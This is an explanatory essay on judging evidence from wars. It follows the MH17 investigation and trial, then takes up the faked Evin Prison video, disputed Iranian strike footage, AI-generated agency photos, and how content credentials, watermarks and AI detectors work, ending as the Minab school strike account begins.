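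To find the launcher's number, Bellingcat collected dozens of pictures that members of Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade had posted online since 2010. Bellingcat's *The Lost Digit* (2016) narrows the candidates to three launchers and compares seven features of each with the launcher in Ukraine, including the outline of the side skirt, the mix of hollow and spoked wheels, and a dent. Only number 332 matched on any of them. A resident of Stary Oskol had posted the video on 23 June 2014, more than three weeks before the crash, when nobody had a reason to invent a link between a Russian launcher and an airliner.

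Finally, three witnesses told investigators in 2015 that they had seen the Buk at the corner that morning, all placing it in the outermost left lane of Illicha Avenue. They could not have copied the photograph, which was still unpublished, but they could have read the VK post. The investigators also had a call intercepted at 09:08, in which Andrey Chernykh, a member of the unit that fetched the launcher, told the people around him to stop in the left lane and "occupy all of it". His phone was using a mast on Illicha Avenue at the time.

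The photograph showed a Russian launcher in Donetsk seven hours before the crash. Only other evidence could connect the launcher to the missile, so Bellingcat went too far when it concluded that the photograph left no doubt that this launcher had shot down the airliner.

### From Donetsk to a field near Pervomaiskyi

The prosecutors traced the convoy eastwards through a series of photographs and videos, and compared the KNMI's estimates with other evidence of the time.

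| Image | Time from shadows | Other evidence of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, Illicha Avenue, Donetsk | 08:48–09:32 | Phone mast, 09:08; VK post, 09:15 |
| Video near a motel, Donetsk | 10:13–10:26 | Time stored in the file, 10:23 |
| Video, Zuhres | 11:27–11:43 | Time stored in the file, 11:39 |
| Photograph, Torez | 12:34–12:47 | Tweet about the launcher passing, 12:07 |
| Video, Snizhne | 13:12–13:57 | Witness further along the route, 13:10 or 13:15 |

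The times for Torez do not quite agree. At 12:42 Leonid Kharchenko, the separatist commander escorting the launcher, said on the phone that he was already outside a supermarket in Snizhne, the next town, with "the toy". The photograph fits that call only if it dates from the very start of the KNMI's window or a little before. Bellingcat's *MH17 The Open Source Evidence* (2015) gives a shadow estimate of around 12:30, and residents told reporters from the Guardian and BuzzFeed that the Buk had come through just after noon. The gap suggests that shadow estimates are less exact than a window given to the minute implies, but it doesn't cast doubt on the route.

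The times people give need the same caution. The magazine Paris Match dated its two pictures of the launcher in Donetsk to around 11:00, but a blogger's analysis of the shadows, cited in Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015), put them between 10:00 and 10:15. Paris Match had stronger evidence about the truck. It called a phone number painted on the side, and the owner said that separatists had stolen the vehicle and that the region had no other like it, according to Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014).

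One image of the convoy came from a source with no part in the war. Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat group publishes satellite images confirming presence of Buk in eastern Ukraine* reports that a commercial satellite photographed the convoy in Makiivka at 11:08 that morning. This supported a dashcam video of the convoy in the same town. Bellingcat had bought parts of the satellite image earlier, but not the part showing the launcher, because it had assumed that the convoy stayed on the main road.

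The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) sets out the evidence for where the missile was fired. A man in Torez photographed a smoke trail from his balcony, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute examined his camera and memory card. An unknown person photographed a trail from a block of flats in Snizhne. Each set of pictures gives only a direction, but the two lines cross slightly west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images of a field there show a dark triangular patch on 20 and 21 July that was absent on 16 July, with tracks as wide as a Buk's running into it. On the morning of the crash, separatists had said on the phone that a Buk was on its way to "Pervomaiske". A fighter who testified under the code M58 said he was beside the field when he heard an explosion and saw a missile zigzag upwards, and that he afterwards saw a Buk with one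 missile missing. A video from Luhansk early the next day also shows the launcher with one missile missing.

### Russia's accounts

At a briefing on 21 July 2014, the Russian Defence Ministry offered material for two explanations of the crash. It showed radar reflections that it said might come from a Ukrainian combat aircraft near the airliner. It also showed satellite pictures of Ukrainian Buks, including two near the village of Zaroshchenske, within range of the flight. Bellingcat's *Zaroshchens'ke Launch Site* (2015) notes that the ministry never explicitly said that a missile had come from there. The two explanations were incompatible, but a government that only wants to spread doubt does not have to choose between them.

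Russia's fighter jet account was the first to fail. According to the Dutch prosecutors, Russia told the Dutch Safety Board soon after the briefing that it had not saved the radar images. Two years later it found them, and a Russian radar specialist concluded that the reflections came from the airliner's own wreckage. Russia then presented the same images as evidence that no missile had come from Pervomaiskyi. Investigators also found pieces of a Buk missile embedded in the aircraft, which ruled out a jet. In a crew member's body they found a fragment shaped like part of a bow tie, and only the newer type of Buk warhead contains pieces with that shape. Defence lawyers objected that the fragment weighed 5.7 grams and that such pieces weigh 8.1 grams, but in a test explosion some of these pieces broke down to 2.5 grams.

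Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk, gave conflicting accounts. It announced that the missile was an old Soviet type that the Russian army no longer used. When photographs of that type in Russian service appeared online, it denied that the airliner had any damage specific to a Buk, according to The Moscow Times' *The Devil in the Details*. It also calculated that the missile was launched near Zaroshchenske, but experts from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Belgian Royal Military Academy could not reproduce its calculations.

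Russia also supplied statements from two supposed eyewitnesses to a Ukrainian missile launch from a third place, Amvrosiivka. Officials had taken the statements separately, but their wording was identical, so at best they counted as one.

A government that didn't know what had happened might also change its account, so the changes alone are only moderate evidence of bad faith. But the items Russia presented as data failed scrutiny for separate reasons, so an overseer has good grounds to distrust the next item from the same ministry. These failures are much weaker evidence of who fired the missile, because an innocent government may also fake evidence to end an argument sooner. The case that a launcher from Russia fired it depends on the convoy, the field and the fragments.

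Material that seemed to incriminate Ukraine deserved the same checks, and some of it was checked. The day before the crash, a Ukrainian military video had shown a Buk at an army base, and many people, especially in the Russian media, thought it was the weapon used. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* reports that Bellingcat took 19 months to locate the base. It was near the city of Izyum, more than 150 kilometres from the crash site, which is far beyond a Buk's range.

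### Error level analysis and the satellite pictures

Bellingcat was right that the ministry's satellite pictures had false dates, but one of its two arguments was bad. Its *Forensic analysis of satellite images* (2015) states that the analysis "clearly and undoubtedly" showed false dates and alteration with Photoshop. Part of that work used error level analysis (ELA).

ELA exploits the way JPEG files store pictures. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards some fine detail, and saving it again at the same quality discards less, because most of that detail has already gone. The analyst saves the picture once more at a known quality and subtracts the result from the version they started with:

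error level of a pixel = |value before saving − value after saving|

An object pasted in from a file with a different history may change more than its surroundings and then look brighter on the map of error levels. DW's *Fake MH17 satellite pics* describes how Bellingcat used this method on two pictures. Bellingcat concluded that someone had probably added clouds to one, to hide ground that would reveal the date, and had altered the area around the launchers in the other.

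Error levels vary in untouched pictures too. Sharp edges and rough textures change more on saving than smooth areas do, so a cloud and a ploughed field will look different even if both are genuine. Adding a caption or frame in an editing program and saving the picture again also alters the error levels, and leaves the program's name in the metadata. Jens Kriese, a German expert in image forensics, told Der Spiegel that the approach was "not very robust", in remarks that *Reading tea leaves* (2015) reproduces, and that a trace of Photoshop in the metadata proved nothing. Sputnik (2015), a Russian state outlet, reported these criticisms and added that Neal Krawetz, whose website Bellingcat had used for the ELA, had distanced himself from the report.

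Suppose, for illustration, that ELA shows suspicious patches in 80% of doctored pictures and 70% of genuine pictures with captions. A suspicious patch then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it should hardly change an overseer's mind.

Bellingcat's other argument was much better. It compared the ground in the ministry's pictures with dated satellite images on Google Earth, and concluded that the picture with the clouds came from between 1 and 18 June 2014. The ground didn't match other images from mid-July, when the ministry said the picture was taken. Anyone could repeat the comparison, and the reference images came from a company that had photographed the area for other customers. The JIT later checked the pictures against images from the European Space Agency and Google Earth, and the KNMI checked the weather. They found that the pictures could not have been taken on the dates Russia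 gave. Russia could not provide the original files.

Better forensic software did not settle the dispute about editing. In 2016 Dill, Lewis and colleagues analysed the pictures with Tungstène, a professional program that applies many filters, and found significant alterations. Bellingcat had invited Lewis to do the analysis, according to an article republished by KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group. The news release called some of the pictures "so heavily manipulated" that they had no credibility as evidence. *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (Parry, 2016) reports that Krawetz called the analysis "outright fraud" after The New York Times covered it. An overseer doesn't have to decide who was right about the filters, because the comparison of dated images does not depend on them.

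The ELA therefore led to a true conclusion but was weak evidence for it, because it would have raised similar suspicions about captioned pictures from an honest ministry. It was also easy to criticize, and a reader who heard only that experts had rejected Bellingcat's method might well have concluded that the pictures were genuine. Scoring the report only on whether its conclusion was true would have given the ELA and the Google Earth comparison equal credit. The same problem arises when engineers reward AI models for correct answers.

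### How the court treated calls, images and claims of forgery

The JIT's independence was open to question because Ukraine was both a member of the team and a party to the war, and its security service had supplied many of the intercepted calls. The other members therefore checked the Ukrainian material. They asked foreign phone companies whether their records matched the international calls. Dutch specialists drove through eastern Ukraine to measure which masts a phone would connect to from different places. Investigators also studied calls unrelated to the Buk, which gave them many more details to test and meant that a forger would have had to fabricate much more.

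Two suspects helped to authenticate the calls. When the JIT published a call in which Igor Girkin, the DPR's defence minister, asked for anti-aircraft weapons, Girkin wrote on VK that he had made it and asked what it had to do with the airliner. His subordinate, Sergey Dubinskiy, admitted that his voice was on a recording in which he said that the separatists had just shot down a fighter, but he claimed that the call was from 16 July. In the same call he said that the day before, his side had captured the village of Marinovka and shot down two other fighters. Both events happened on 16 July, so the call was from 17 July.

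The suspects' explanations also clashed. Dubinskiy said someone had manipulated intercepted calls. Oleg Pulatov, another separatist officer and the only defendant whose lawyers took part in the trial, said the calls were real but the speakers were pretending to have a working Buk to deceive the enemy. Pulatov's explanation fails because residents photographed the Buk on the road the speakers were describing.

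The District Court of The Hague gave judgment on 17 November 2022. Experts had examined the images and calls it relied on and found no sign of tampering, but that is only weak evidence that any single file is authentic. The court's better argument was that many kinds of evidence agreed and that much of it had appeared quickly. The court found it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much consistent evidence so fast. This argument would be weaker if all the evidence had been handled by Ukrainians, but the satellite images and the fragments from the victims' bodies had not.

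The court considered Almaz-Antey's evidence even though the Russian state owned the company. It accepted that the company knew the weapon better than anyone, but noted that the company had an interest in the outcome and that Russian authorities had repeatedly presented forged material. It therefore required Almaz-Antey to show its work clearly enough for others to verify, which the company failed to do. Pulatov's lawyers also submitted reports from an American agency that reached the same conclusions. The court gave these reports almost no weight because the agency had repeated Almaz-Antey's assumptions without doing any investigation of its own.

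The agency's reports also suggested that a Ukrainian crew near Zaroshchenske had fired at an Air India aircraft to the east and hit MH17 by mistake. The court rejected this because the Air India flight was already far out of range. A Buk missile also steers by radar signals that the launcher sends out and the target reflects, so a launcher aiming east could not have guided a missile to an airliner approaching from the north-west.

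The court assessed witness M58's statements by how likely he was to remember what they described. It gave little weight to the times, distances and altitudes he reported, because they varied between interviews. It believed his account of the launch, and of the fighters' joy turning to horror when they learned they had hit a passenger plane.

The court sentenced Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko in absentia to life in prison for causing the crash and for 298 murders. Dubinskiy had arranged the Buk launcher's transport, and Kharchenko had escorted and guarded it. The court could not establish that Girkin knew about this Buk before it fired, but it convicted him because he commanded the force, could have decided whether to use such a weapon, and accepted its use.

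The court acquitted Pulatov. He had known about the launcher, met the convoy in Snizhne and exchanged missed calls with a phone that the court linked to the crew. But Kharchenko already had his orders from Dubinskiy, and the judges saw no evidence that Pulatov had contributed to the launcher's use or could have stopped it. They called the prosecutors' theory that he linked the crew with the DPR's aircraft spotters "speculative at best". They also criticised the prosecutors for publishing parts of the case file online during the trial without including the defence's objections.

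The court was certain about the weapon and the field, but it could not establish what each member of the crew did, who ordered the launch or why. It thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The JIT's *MH17 Rapport* (2023) states that the team suspended its investigation in February 2023 because it had no leads left, and that its findings could not support charges against anyone else.

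Sputnik (2022) reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry called the trial politically ordered and said all the prosecution's conclusions depended on anonymous testimony. The second claim is false, since the court also relied on fragments, satellite images and phone records. The ministry had a fairer complaint about gaps in the evidence, including radar data that it said Ukraine had refused to hand over.

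### The rulings of 2025

The Dutch court had judged four men, and in 2025 two international bodies decided whether Russia itself was responsible. Australia and the Netherlands had brought a case to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. On 12 May a clear majority of the Council found that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, as the UK Government announced.

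On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025), the court found that Russia had added to the relatives' suffering by denying involvement and obstructing investigations. The judges did not decide whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired the missile. They considered this unnecessary because Russia controlled both, according to Newser's *European Court*. Citing the judgment as proof that a Russian crew fired the missile therefore overstates what the court found.

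The Kremlin said it considered the European judgment void. On 18 September 2025, Russia appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice (American Society of International Law). It contested the decision "on all grounds", including the factual findings (AP, 2025). Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) adds that Moscow objected to an investigation led by the Netherlands, which it called an interested party, and to evidence from Ukraine that it called "fabricated".

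Russia has a point that the rulings in The Hague, Montreal and Strasbourg are not fully independent, since much of the evidence before them came from the same investigation. But the objection doesn't apply to the Stary Oskol video, which a Russian resident had posted before the crash, or to the commercial satellite image of the convoy, because neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands made them.

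## The Evin Prison video: a fabricated recording of a real strike

In the MH17 case, Russia used misdated satellite pictures to support a false account. The Evin Prison video is a stranger case because somebody fabricated a recording of a real event. On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. A six-second black-and-white clip then appeared, seeming to show the explosion at the entrance. DW's *Fact check* (2025) lists The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD among the newsrooms that used the clip and later deleted it.

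### The strike and the first posts

Israel's defence minister confirmed the strike at 13:21 Tehran time, and Iran's judiciary also confirmed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) puts the bombing between 11:17 and 12:18, based on satellite images, heat data, informed sources and the first online reports. The bombs fell during visiting hours, destroying the main southern entrance and damaging buildings hundreds of metres apart, including the clinic and the visitation hall. Iranian officials counted 80 dead. The number of bombs is less certain. Human Rights Watch found eight apparent impact sites, while satellite analysis by Forensic Architecture (2025), a research group that reconstructs attacks, suggests six strikes.

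The clip appeared before the bombing was over. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, an investigation for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) found that the X account @KarNiloufar posted it at 12:05. The earliest video they could find from an apparently ordinary user came about a minute later and showed the aftermath.

@KarNiloufar belonged to a network of more than 50 accounts. All were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of 2025. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain, and they posted mostly from desktop computers during office hours. Many real people do one of these things, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for 50 strangers to do all of them. The accounts also worked together on the day of the strike. One announced the explosion at 11:52, and from 12:36 several told people in Tehran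 that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners.

It is less clear who ran the network. Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency or its contractor is the most likely answer, with an American agency as the main alternative, but say they cannot attribute it conclusively. Their best argument is the timing, which suggests that the operators knew about the strike in advance. The clip appeared 48 minutes after the first bombs, which might have been enough time for a team that already had a photograph of the gate, but a second, professionally edited video followed within an hour of the last strike. *In Mideast, The Warfare Goes Online* (Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, 2025) also reports that posts in Persian foreshadowed the attack hours beforehand. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared the clip, but this is weaker evidence because he would probably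 have shared it if he believed it was real, as editors in London and New York also believed.

It is unclear where the clip first appeared. Taouk and Hair (2025), who examined it for Australia's ABC, report that GetReal, a deepfake detection company, traced the earliest version it found to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society". They don't say when the clip was posted there, so that post may have come before or after the one on X.

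### Why newsrooms believed it

The editors who used the clip had some reason to trust it. They knew that Israel had bombed the prison, and the gate in the clip matched the real gate on Google Street View. A senior Israeli minister had also posted it. The picture was poor, but people expect that from a security camera. The low quality and lack of colour also made it harder to find the original with a reverse image search.

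None of this was much evidence that the clip was genuine. A security camera at the gate would have shown the real gate, but so would a fake made from a photograph of it, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Sa'ar was in a position to know that Israel had bombed the prison, but not necessarily whether a camera there had recorded it, and he had an interest in how the strike was perceived.

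Editors could also have asked how the recording got out. The camera would have belonged to an Iranian prison, and bombs were still falling there when an anonymous account posted the footage. A hacker or a guard might have leaked it, but someone would have had to explain how before the clip deserved much trust.

### What exposed the clip

A photograph of the entrance that Voice of America's Persian service had used in a May 2023 article exposed the clip as fabricated. GetReal found that the photograph matched the video's first frame, and DW noticed the same missing tiles to the left of the entrance and the same bare shrubs in the lower right corner of both. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) dates the article to 2021, but both dates are long before the strike.

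The shrubs are the most useful detail. The older photograph was evidently taken in winter, and pictures of the prison from the days after the bombing show trees and bushes in full leaf. Suppose a genuine recording from late June would show leafless shrubs in that corner one time in a hundred, perhaps because they had died. An animation of the winter photograph would almost always show them. On these invented figures, the bare shrubs are about 100 times more probable if the clip is fake. The identical framing makes a fake more probable still, because a photographer is unlikely to have stood exactly where a security camera hangs.

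Other faults are less decisive. The straight edges of a door wobble during the explosion, and a label in the corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* mentions an incorrect sign above the door and inconsistencies in the blast. But heavy compression can distort edges and lettering, and a camera in Iran may well have English software.

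Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of GetReal, said the clip was too degraded for his company's models to analyse properly. He thought someone had probably animated the old photograph with an image-to-video generator. The strongest evidence against the clip therefore came from finding an older image and looking at the plants, which any newsroom could have done.

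### Whether it happened and whether the footage shows it

Israel bombed the entrance to Evin Prison, but the separate claim that this clip shows the bombing is almost certainly false. Satellite images, both governments' statements and videos of the rubble support the report of the strike without the clip, so an overseer who learns that the clip is fake has no reason to doubt the strike. The New York Times sensibly kept its report of the strike, removed the clip and told readers that the footage appeared to have been manipulated.

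A fake recording of a real strike can mislead viewers about what it was like. The Evin clip shows one neat explosion at a gate, which fits the story that Israel was opening the prison to free the people inside. The real bombs killed prisoners, visitors and staff, and damaged the wards where political prisoners lived.

Fake recordings can also make it look as if several sources agree. The network behind the Evin clip later put it into a fake news bulletin with BBC Persian's branding, so the bulletin was not an independent second source. The BBC confirmed that it had not made the bulletin, and BBC Persian had already called the clip fabricated.

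Investigators who work out where and when a video was filmed can easily take that as proof that the footage is genuine. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS, points out that a correct location makes the event more plausible but does not show that the footage is genuine. Miscaptioned and edited videos have always had this problem, but a forger can now turn a photograph of the right place into a moving scene that matches the map. Chatbots make the same mistake when they confidently locate artificial images.

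### The disputed Borhan Street video

Investigators disagreed much more about another video from the same war. On 15 June 2025, two explosions struck the Tajrish district of Tehran, on and around Borhan Street. Iranian state television broadcast what looked like security-camera footage of them on 3 July, according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025). In the footage, one blast hits the upper floors of a building, and the other hits a busy junction and throws cars into the air. Nobody denied that the strikes happened, although Iranian media reported death tolls ranging from 12 to 18.

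BBC Persian (2025) compared the video with pictures taken just after the attack and during repairs some days later, and concluded that it was authentic. Other investigators matched the buildings and worked out the coordinates of both strikes. But WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which brings in specialists to examine suspected fakes, found signs of generative AI with some of its tools. Its experts also noticed patches of blur and thought the blast moved the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. Farid and BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found no conclusive sign of fakery in the same footage.

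These findings are compatible because the two groups tested different things. Geolocation can show that the background is the real junction, and AI detection may show that someone altered part of the picture. If somebody had added a larger fireball to a genuine recording, both groups would have been right.

Neither kind of evidence settles the question. The video was filmed from a screen and has no metadata. Filming a screen and compressing the result can produce odd patches of blur. The match with the wreckage is weaker evidence than it looks, because state television showed the video 18 days after the strikes, and by then a forger could have studied plenty of pictures of the damage. Alimardani and Gregory, like the WITNESS staff, write that the video circulated on 15 June, but that was the date of the strikes.

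Still, faking the whole scene would have taken a lot of work for little gain, since Iran already had good evidence of a deadly strike. A judge might reasonably be 99% sure of the strikes and about 85% sure that the video is an unaltered recording of them. The original file from the city's camera, or footage of the same seconds from another angle, would help more than another detector. Ynetnews' *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* published the video with a warning that nobody had independently verified it, which was sensible for a newsroom with neither the original file nor a second angle.

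In 2026, people reposted the video as footage of new American and Israeli attacks. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* searched for individual frames and found The New Arab's report from the previous July. Even a perfect AI detector would not have caught the wrong date, and geolocation would only have confirmed that the scene was in Tehran.

### How SalamPix pictures reached Der Spiegel

In early 2026, some fakes reached newspapers through professional picture agencies. The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca passed them on to the German databases dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, where Der Spiegel found them. The Dutch national agency ANP also received them and supplied the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. In *Fact check*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report that their employer, DW, had used SalamPix pictures too.

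Each company had a reason to trust its supplier. Kaptur's *A Question of Trust*, an essay by the picture-industry veteran Paul Melcher, explains that agencies usually vet a supplier once and then accept what it sends. Abaca knew SalamPix, the German databases knew Abaca, and the newspapers knew the databases. German courts also recognise a doctrine called agency privilege, which lets publishers rely on a recognised agency's material until they have a concrete reason for doubt.

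The courts accept it because of the volume of pictures. ANP receives about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and spending one minute on each would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Contracts take less work, but they mainly determine who is to blame afterwards. The German agency dpa, for example, forbids AI-generated news pictures, makes its regular suppliers agree to the same rule, and says its newsroom reviews what they send.

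A chain like this is less safe than it looks. If four companies each examined a picture independently and each caught nine fakes in ten, only one fake in 10,000 would get through, but if the last three trusted the first company's check, one in ten would. With SalamPix, even the first check was unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, an Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, without labelling them. Abaca's chief executive acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work.

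The Belgian agency Belga warned that something was wrong with SalamPix. ANP examined the pictures and their metadata, found several signs of fakery, and blocked about 1,000 images. Der Spiegel then gave five suspicious pictures to Neuramancer, a German forensics company, which judged three likely to be AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier, the supreme leader Ali Khamenei with his son, and an embassy in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the AI tool Flux 2. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no problem, so a picture from SalamPix was not necessarily fake.

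Some of the faults were visible without special software. In a street scene that supposedly showed a missile strike, the writing on a wall and a car was not in any language, and the walls and windows bulged. Another picture supposedly showed an armed man shooting at protesters in January 2026, but his shoes did not match and part of a hand was missing. Iranian security forces did kill thousands of people during those protests, so this was another fake picture of something real. Not all the fakes flattered the government, but even an unflattering one makes it easier to dismiss genuine pictures of the killings.

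Melcher argues that the system worked because the agencies found the fakes and withdrew them. This is only partly right, since Baig and Kietzmann found typical AI errors in a SalamPix picture of a protest from November 2022, more than three years before anyone blocked the agency. Melcher also thinks that sharing responsibility along the chain gives everyone a reason to check. That is hard to accept after SalamPix, because each company also had a reason to assume that someone else had checked.

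Such mistakes are becoming more common. Melcher cites a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hanover, of 534 people in the industry, in which 23.6% of media outlets had published AI-generated material by accident, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The figures can include only mistakes that the outlets discovered.

An AI model searching for one of these pictures could have found it in several respected publications and counted them as independent sources, even though all the copies came through one supplier.

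### How content credentials work

The agencies passed on pictures without a reliable record of where they came from. Content credentials are an attempt to put that record into the file itself. The usual technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. The camera records some statements about the picture, such as the time and the model of camera. C2PA calls these statements assertions.
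2. The camera computes a hash of the image data and stores it as another assertion. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash. The calculation skips the part of the file where the credential itself will go.
3. The camera lists the assertions, with a hash of each one, in a short record called the claim. Nobody can then change the recorded time, for example, without creating a mismatch.
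4. The camera signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key could have made it. The public key is in a certificate that identifies the signer.
5. A reader's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and looks for the organisation that issued the certificate on a list of trusted issuers. Without this list, a forger could make a certificate in the name of any camera company.
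6. If someone crops the picture in a compatible program, the program adds a new claim with a new hash and signature. It records the crop and keeps the earlier credential, so that readers can follow the edit history back to the camera.

In symbols, the software accepts the credential if

H(image data) = stored hash, and Verify(public key, claim, signature) = true,

and if the certificate leads back to a trusted issuer. This is strong evidence that nobody has changed the file since the signer signed it. It is no evidence that the signer's statements are true.

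A photographer can therefore take a correctly signed picture of a staged scene. The credential can show which camera took the picture, and when and where if the camera records that, but not whether the people in it were actors. A photographer can also take a signed picture of a screen. If somebody had filmed the Borhan Street monitor with a credentialed phone, the signature would have been valid whether the recording on the monitor was real or fake.

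A signer can also make mistakes, be dishonest or lose control of a key. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its authentication service, after a user showed that a fault in the Z6III camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign an image it had not taken. Revoking certificates stops further abuse but casts doubt on the genuine pictures signed with them. If SalamPix had signed everything it sent to Abaca, readers could have been sure only that the pictures came from SalamPix, which nobody disputed.

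The most common problem is that credentials get lost. Many platforms remove them when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot does not preserve them. In the Evin case, WITNESS received a genuine video of smoke over the prison from a Tehran resident, who had sent it over WhatsApp. It would probably have arrived without credentials even if the resident's phone had created them. The fake had none either, so checking for credentials would not have distinguished the two videos.

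Credentials can also endanger the people who film, because a precise time, location or device serial number could lead the police to them. But C2PA allows people to remove some assertions, and a certificate can identify a device's maker rather than its owner. Alimardani and Gregory argue that such systems should record how someone made an image, including any use of AI, but never tie the image to a person's identity. Getting footage out of Iran is a more basic problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, the authorities cut internet connectivity to about 1% of its normal level after 28 February 2026, which left most people unable to send any.

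Adoption of credentials is further along in cameras and AI tools than on the platforms where people see pictures. By 2026 Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon all had cameras that could sign photographs, and Google's Pixel 10 phones did so by default. But when The Washington Post uploaded a credentialed video from OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial, and that sign was in the description. Melcher thinks credentials will take years to work everywhere.

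News sites do not reliably keep even simpler records. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the press, sampled 20 images from Der Spiegel's website for *Spiegel Online (German)*. The metadata named the creator in 19 images but included a caption in only one. The fields for recording AI tools were empty in all 20. Anyone can edit these fields, which are ordinary metadata rather than content credentials, and an empty field does not show that nobody used AI.

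### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID adds one to the output of its image and video generators. Google trains two neural networks together. One changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and the other learns to recognise the pattern even after someone has cropped, compressed or recoloured the picture. Some systems also use a watermark as an identifier, so that software can find a stored copy of a credential that a platform has removed.

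If the SynthID detector finds its pattern, a Google tool very probably generated or edited at least part of the picture. If it doesn't, the picture may still come from another company's generator, or someone may have deliberately damaged the watermark. People who want to deceive others will tend to choose tools without watermarks, so the method mostly catches careless people. During the June 2025 war, some fake videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv still carried the logo of Veo, Google's video generator.

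A watermark also cannot show how much of a picture is artificial. A newspaper might sharpen a genuine photograph with an AI tool that adds a watermark. A government could deliberately make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph of a massacre and then announce that it contains an AI watermark. An overseer who finds a watermark should therefore look for an earlier copy without one before deciding that the scene is fake.

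### AI detectors

Detectors are used for pictures and videos without a credential or watermark. They are usually neural networks trained to pick up statistical differences between real and artificial examples, and they give a score, such as a 73% likelihood that AI made an image. Alimardani and Gregory point out that users cannot interpret the score unless they know how reliable the detector is on that kind of material. Many detectors handle only one type of fake, and most do poorly on the compressed copies that circulate on social media.

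Tests on real-world material support this. For the benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video and 1,975 images that people had encountered online in 2024, rather than the tidier collections researchers often use. Open-source detectors did far worse on this material than on earlier benchmarks. The best commercial detectors were right about 78% of the time for video and 82% for images, but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. Detectors and generators have changed since, so these figures are only a rough guide to current tools.

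If a detector is right 78% of the time on both fake and genuine videos, it flags 78% of the fakes and 22% of the genuine ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 ÷ 0.22, or about 3.5. The flag should make an overseer somewhat more confident that a video is fake, but the bare shrubs in the Evin clip are much stronger evidence.

How to use a detector also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose ANP ran one on its 60,000 daily images, 60 of which were fake, and the detector was right 80% of the time on both fake and genuine images. It would catch 48 fakes and wrongly flag 11,988 genuine pictures, so only about 0.4% of the flagged pictures would be fake. If a tip gave ANP reason to think that half of one supplier's pictures were fake, a flagged picture from that supplier would have an 80% chance of being fake. This may be why Belga's warning mattered so much.

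It also helps to find a clearer copy. Full Fact investigated a popular compilation of four explosion clips. Experts thought three were probably artificial and one was probably real. Most copies were too blurry to judge, but the earliest one Full Fact found, on Instagram, was sharp enough to show the errors.

Detectors are most useful alongside a method that fails for different reasons. In May 2025, NBC News worked out where someone had filmed a video of crowds at an aid site in Gaza, while GetReal searched it for traces of AI and found none. A fake would have had to match the real site as well as get past the detector, and few forgeries could do both in 2025. NBC Miami overstated the findings when it reported that they "proved" AI had not made the video, because a good enough fake would leave no trace that GetReal could find.

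## The Minab school strike: reaching a finding while the official report is withheld

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles wrecked the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Girls and boys studied there on separate floors, though many reports called it a girls' school.

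Israel admitted within hours that it had bombed Evin Prison, but the United States has never formally accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike, and the Pentagon has not published its report on it. Outside investigators still identified the United States as the likely attacker within a week, using satellite images, videos, and remarks American officials made while discussing other subjects.

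### The first week

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, according to the Associated Press (2026). It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) reports that a satellite image from 10:23 shows the school intact and that a video of the attack was online by 11:47, so the strike happened in the 84 minutes between them. Iranian officials put it at about 10:45.

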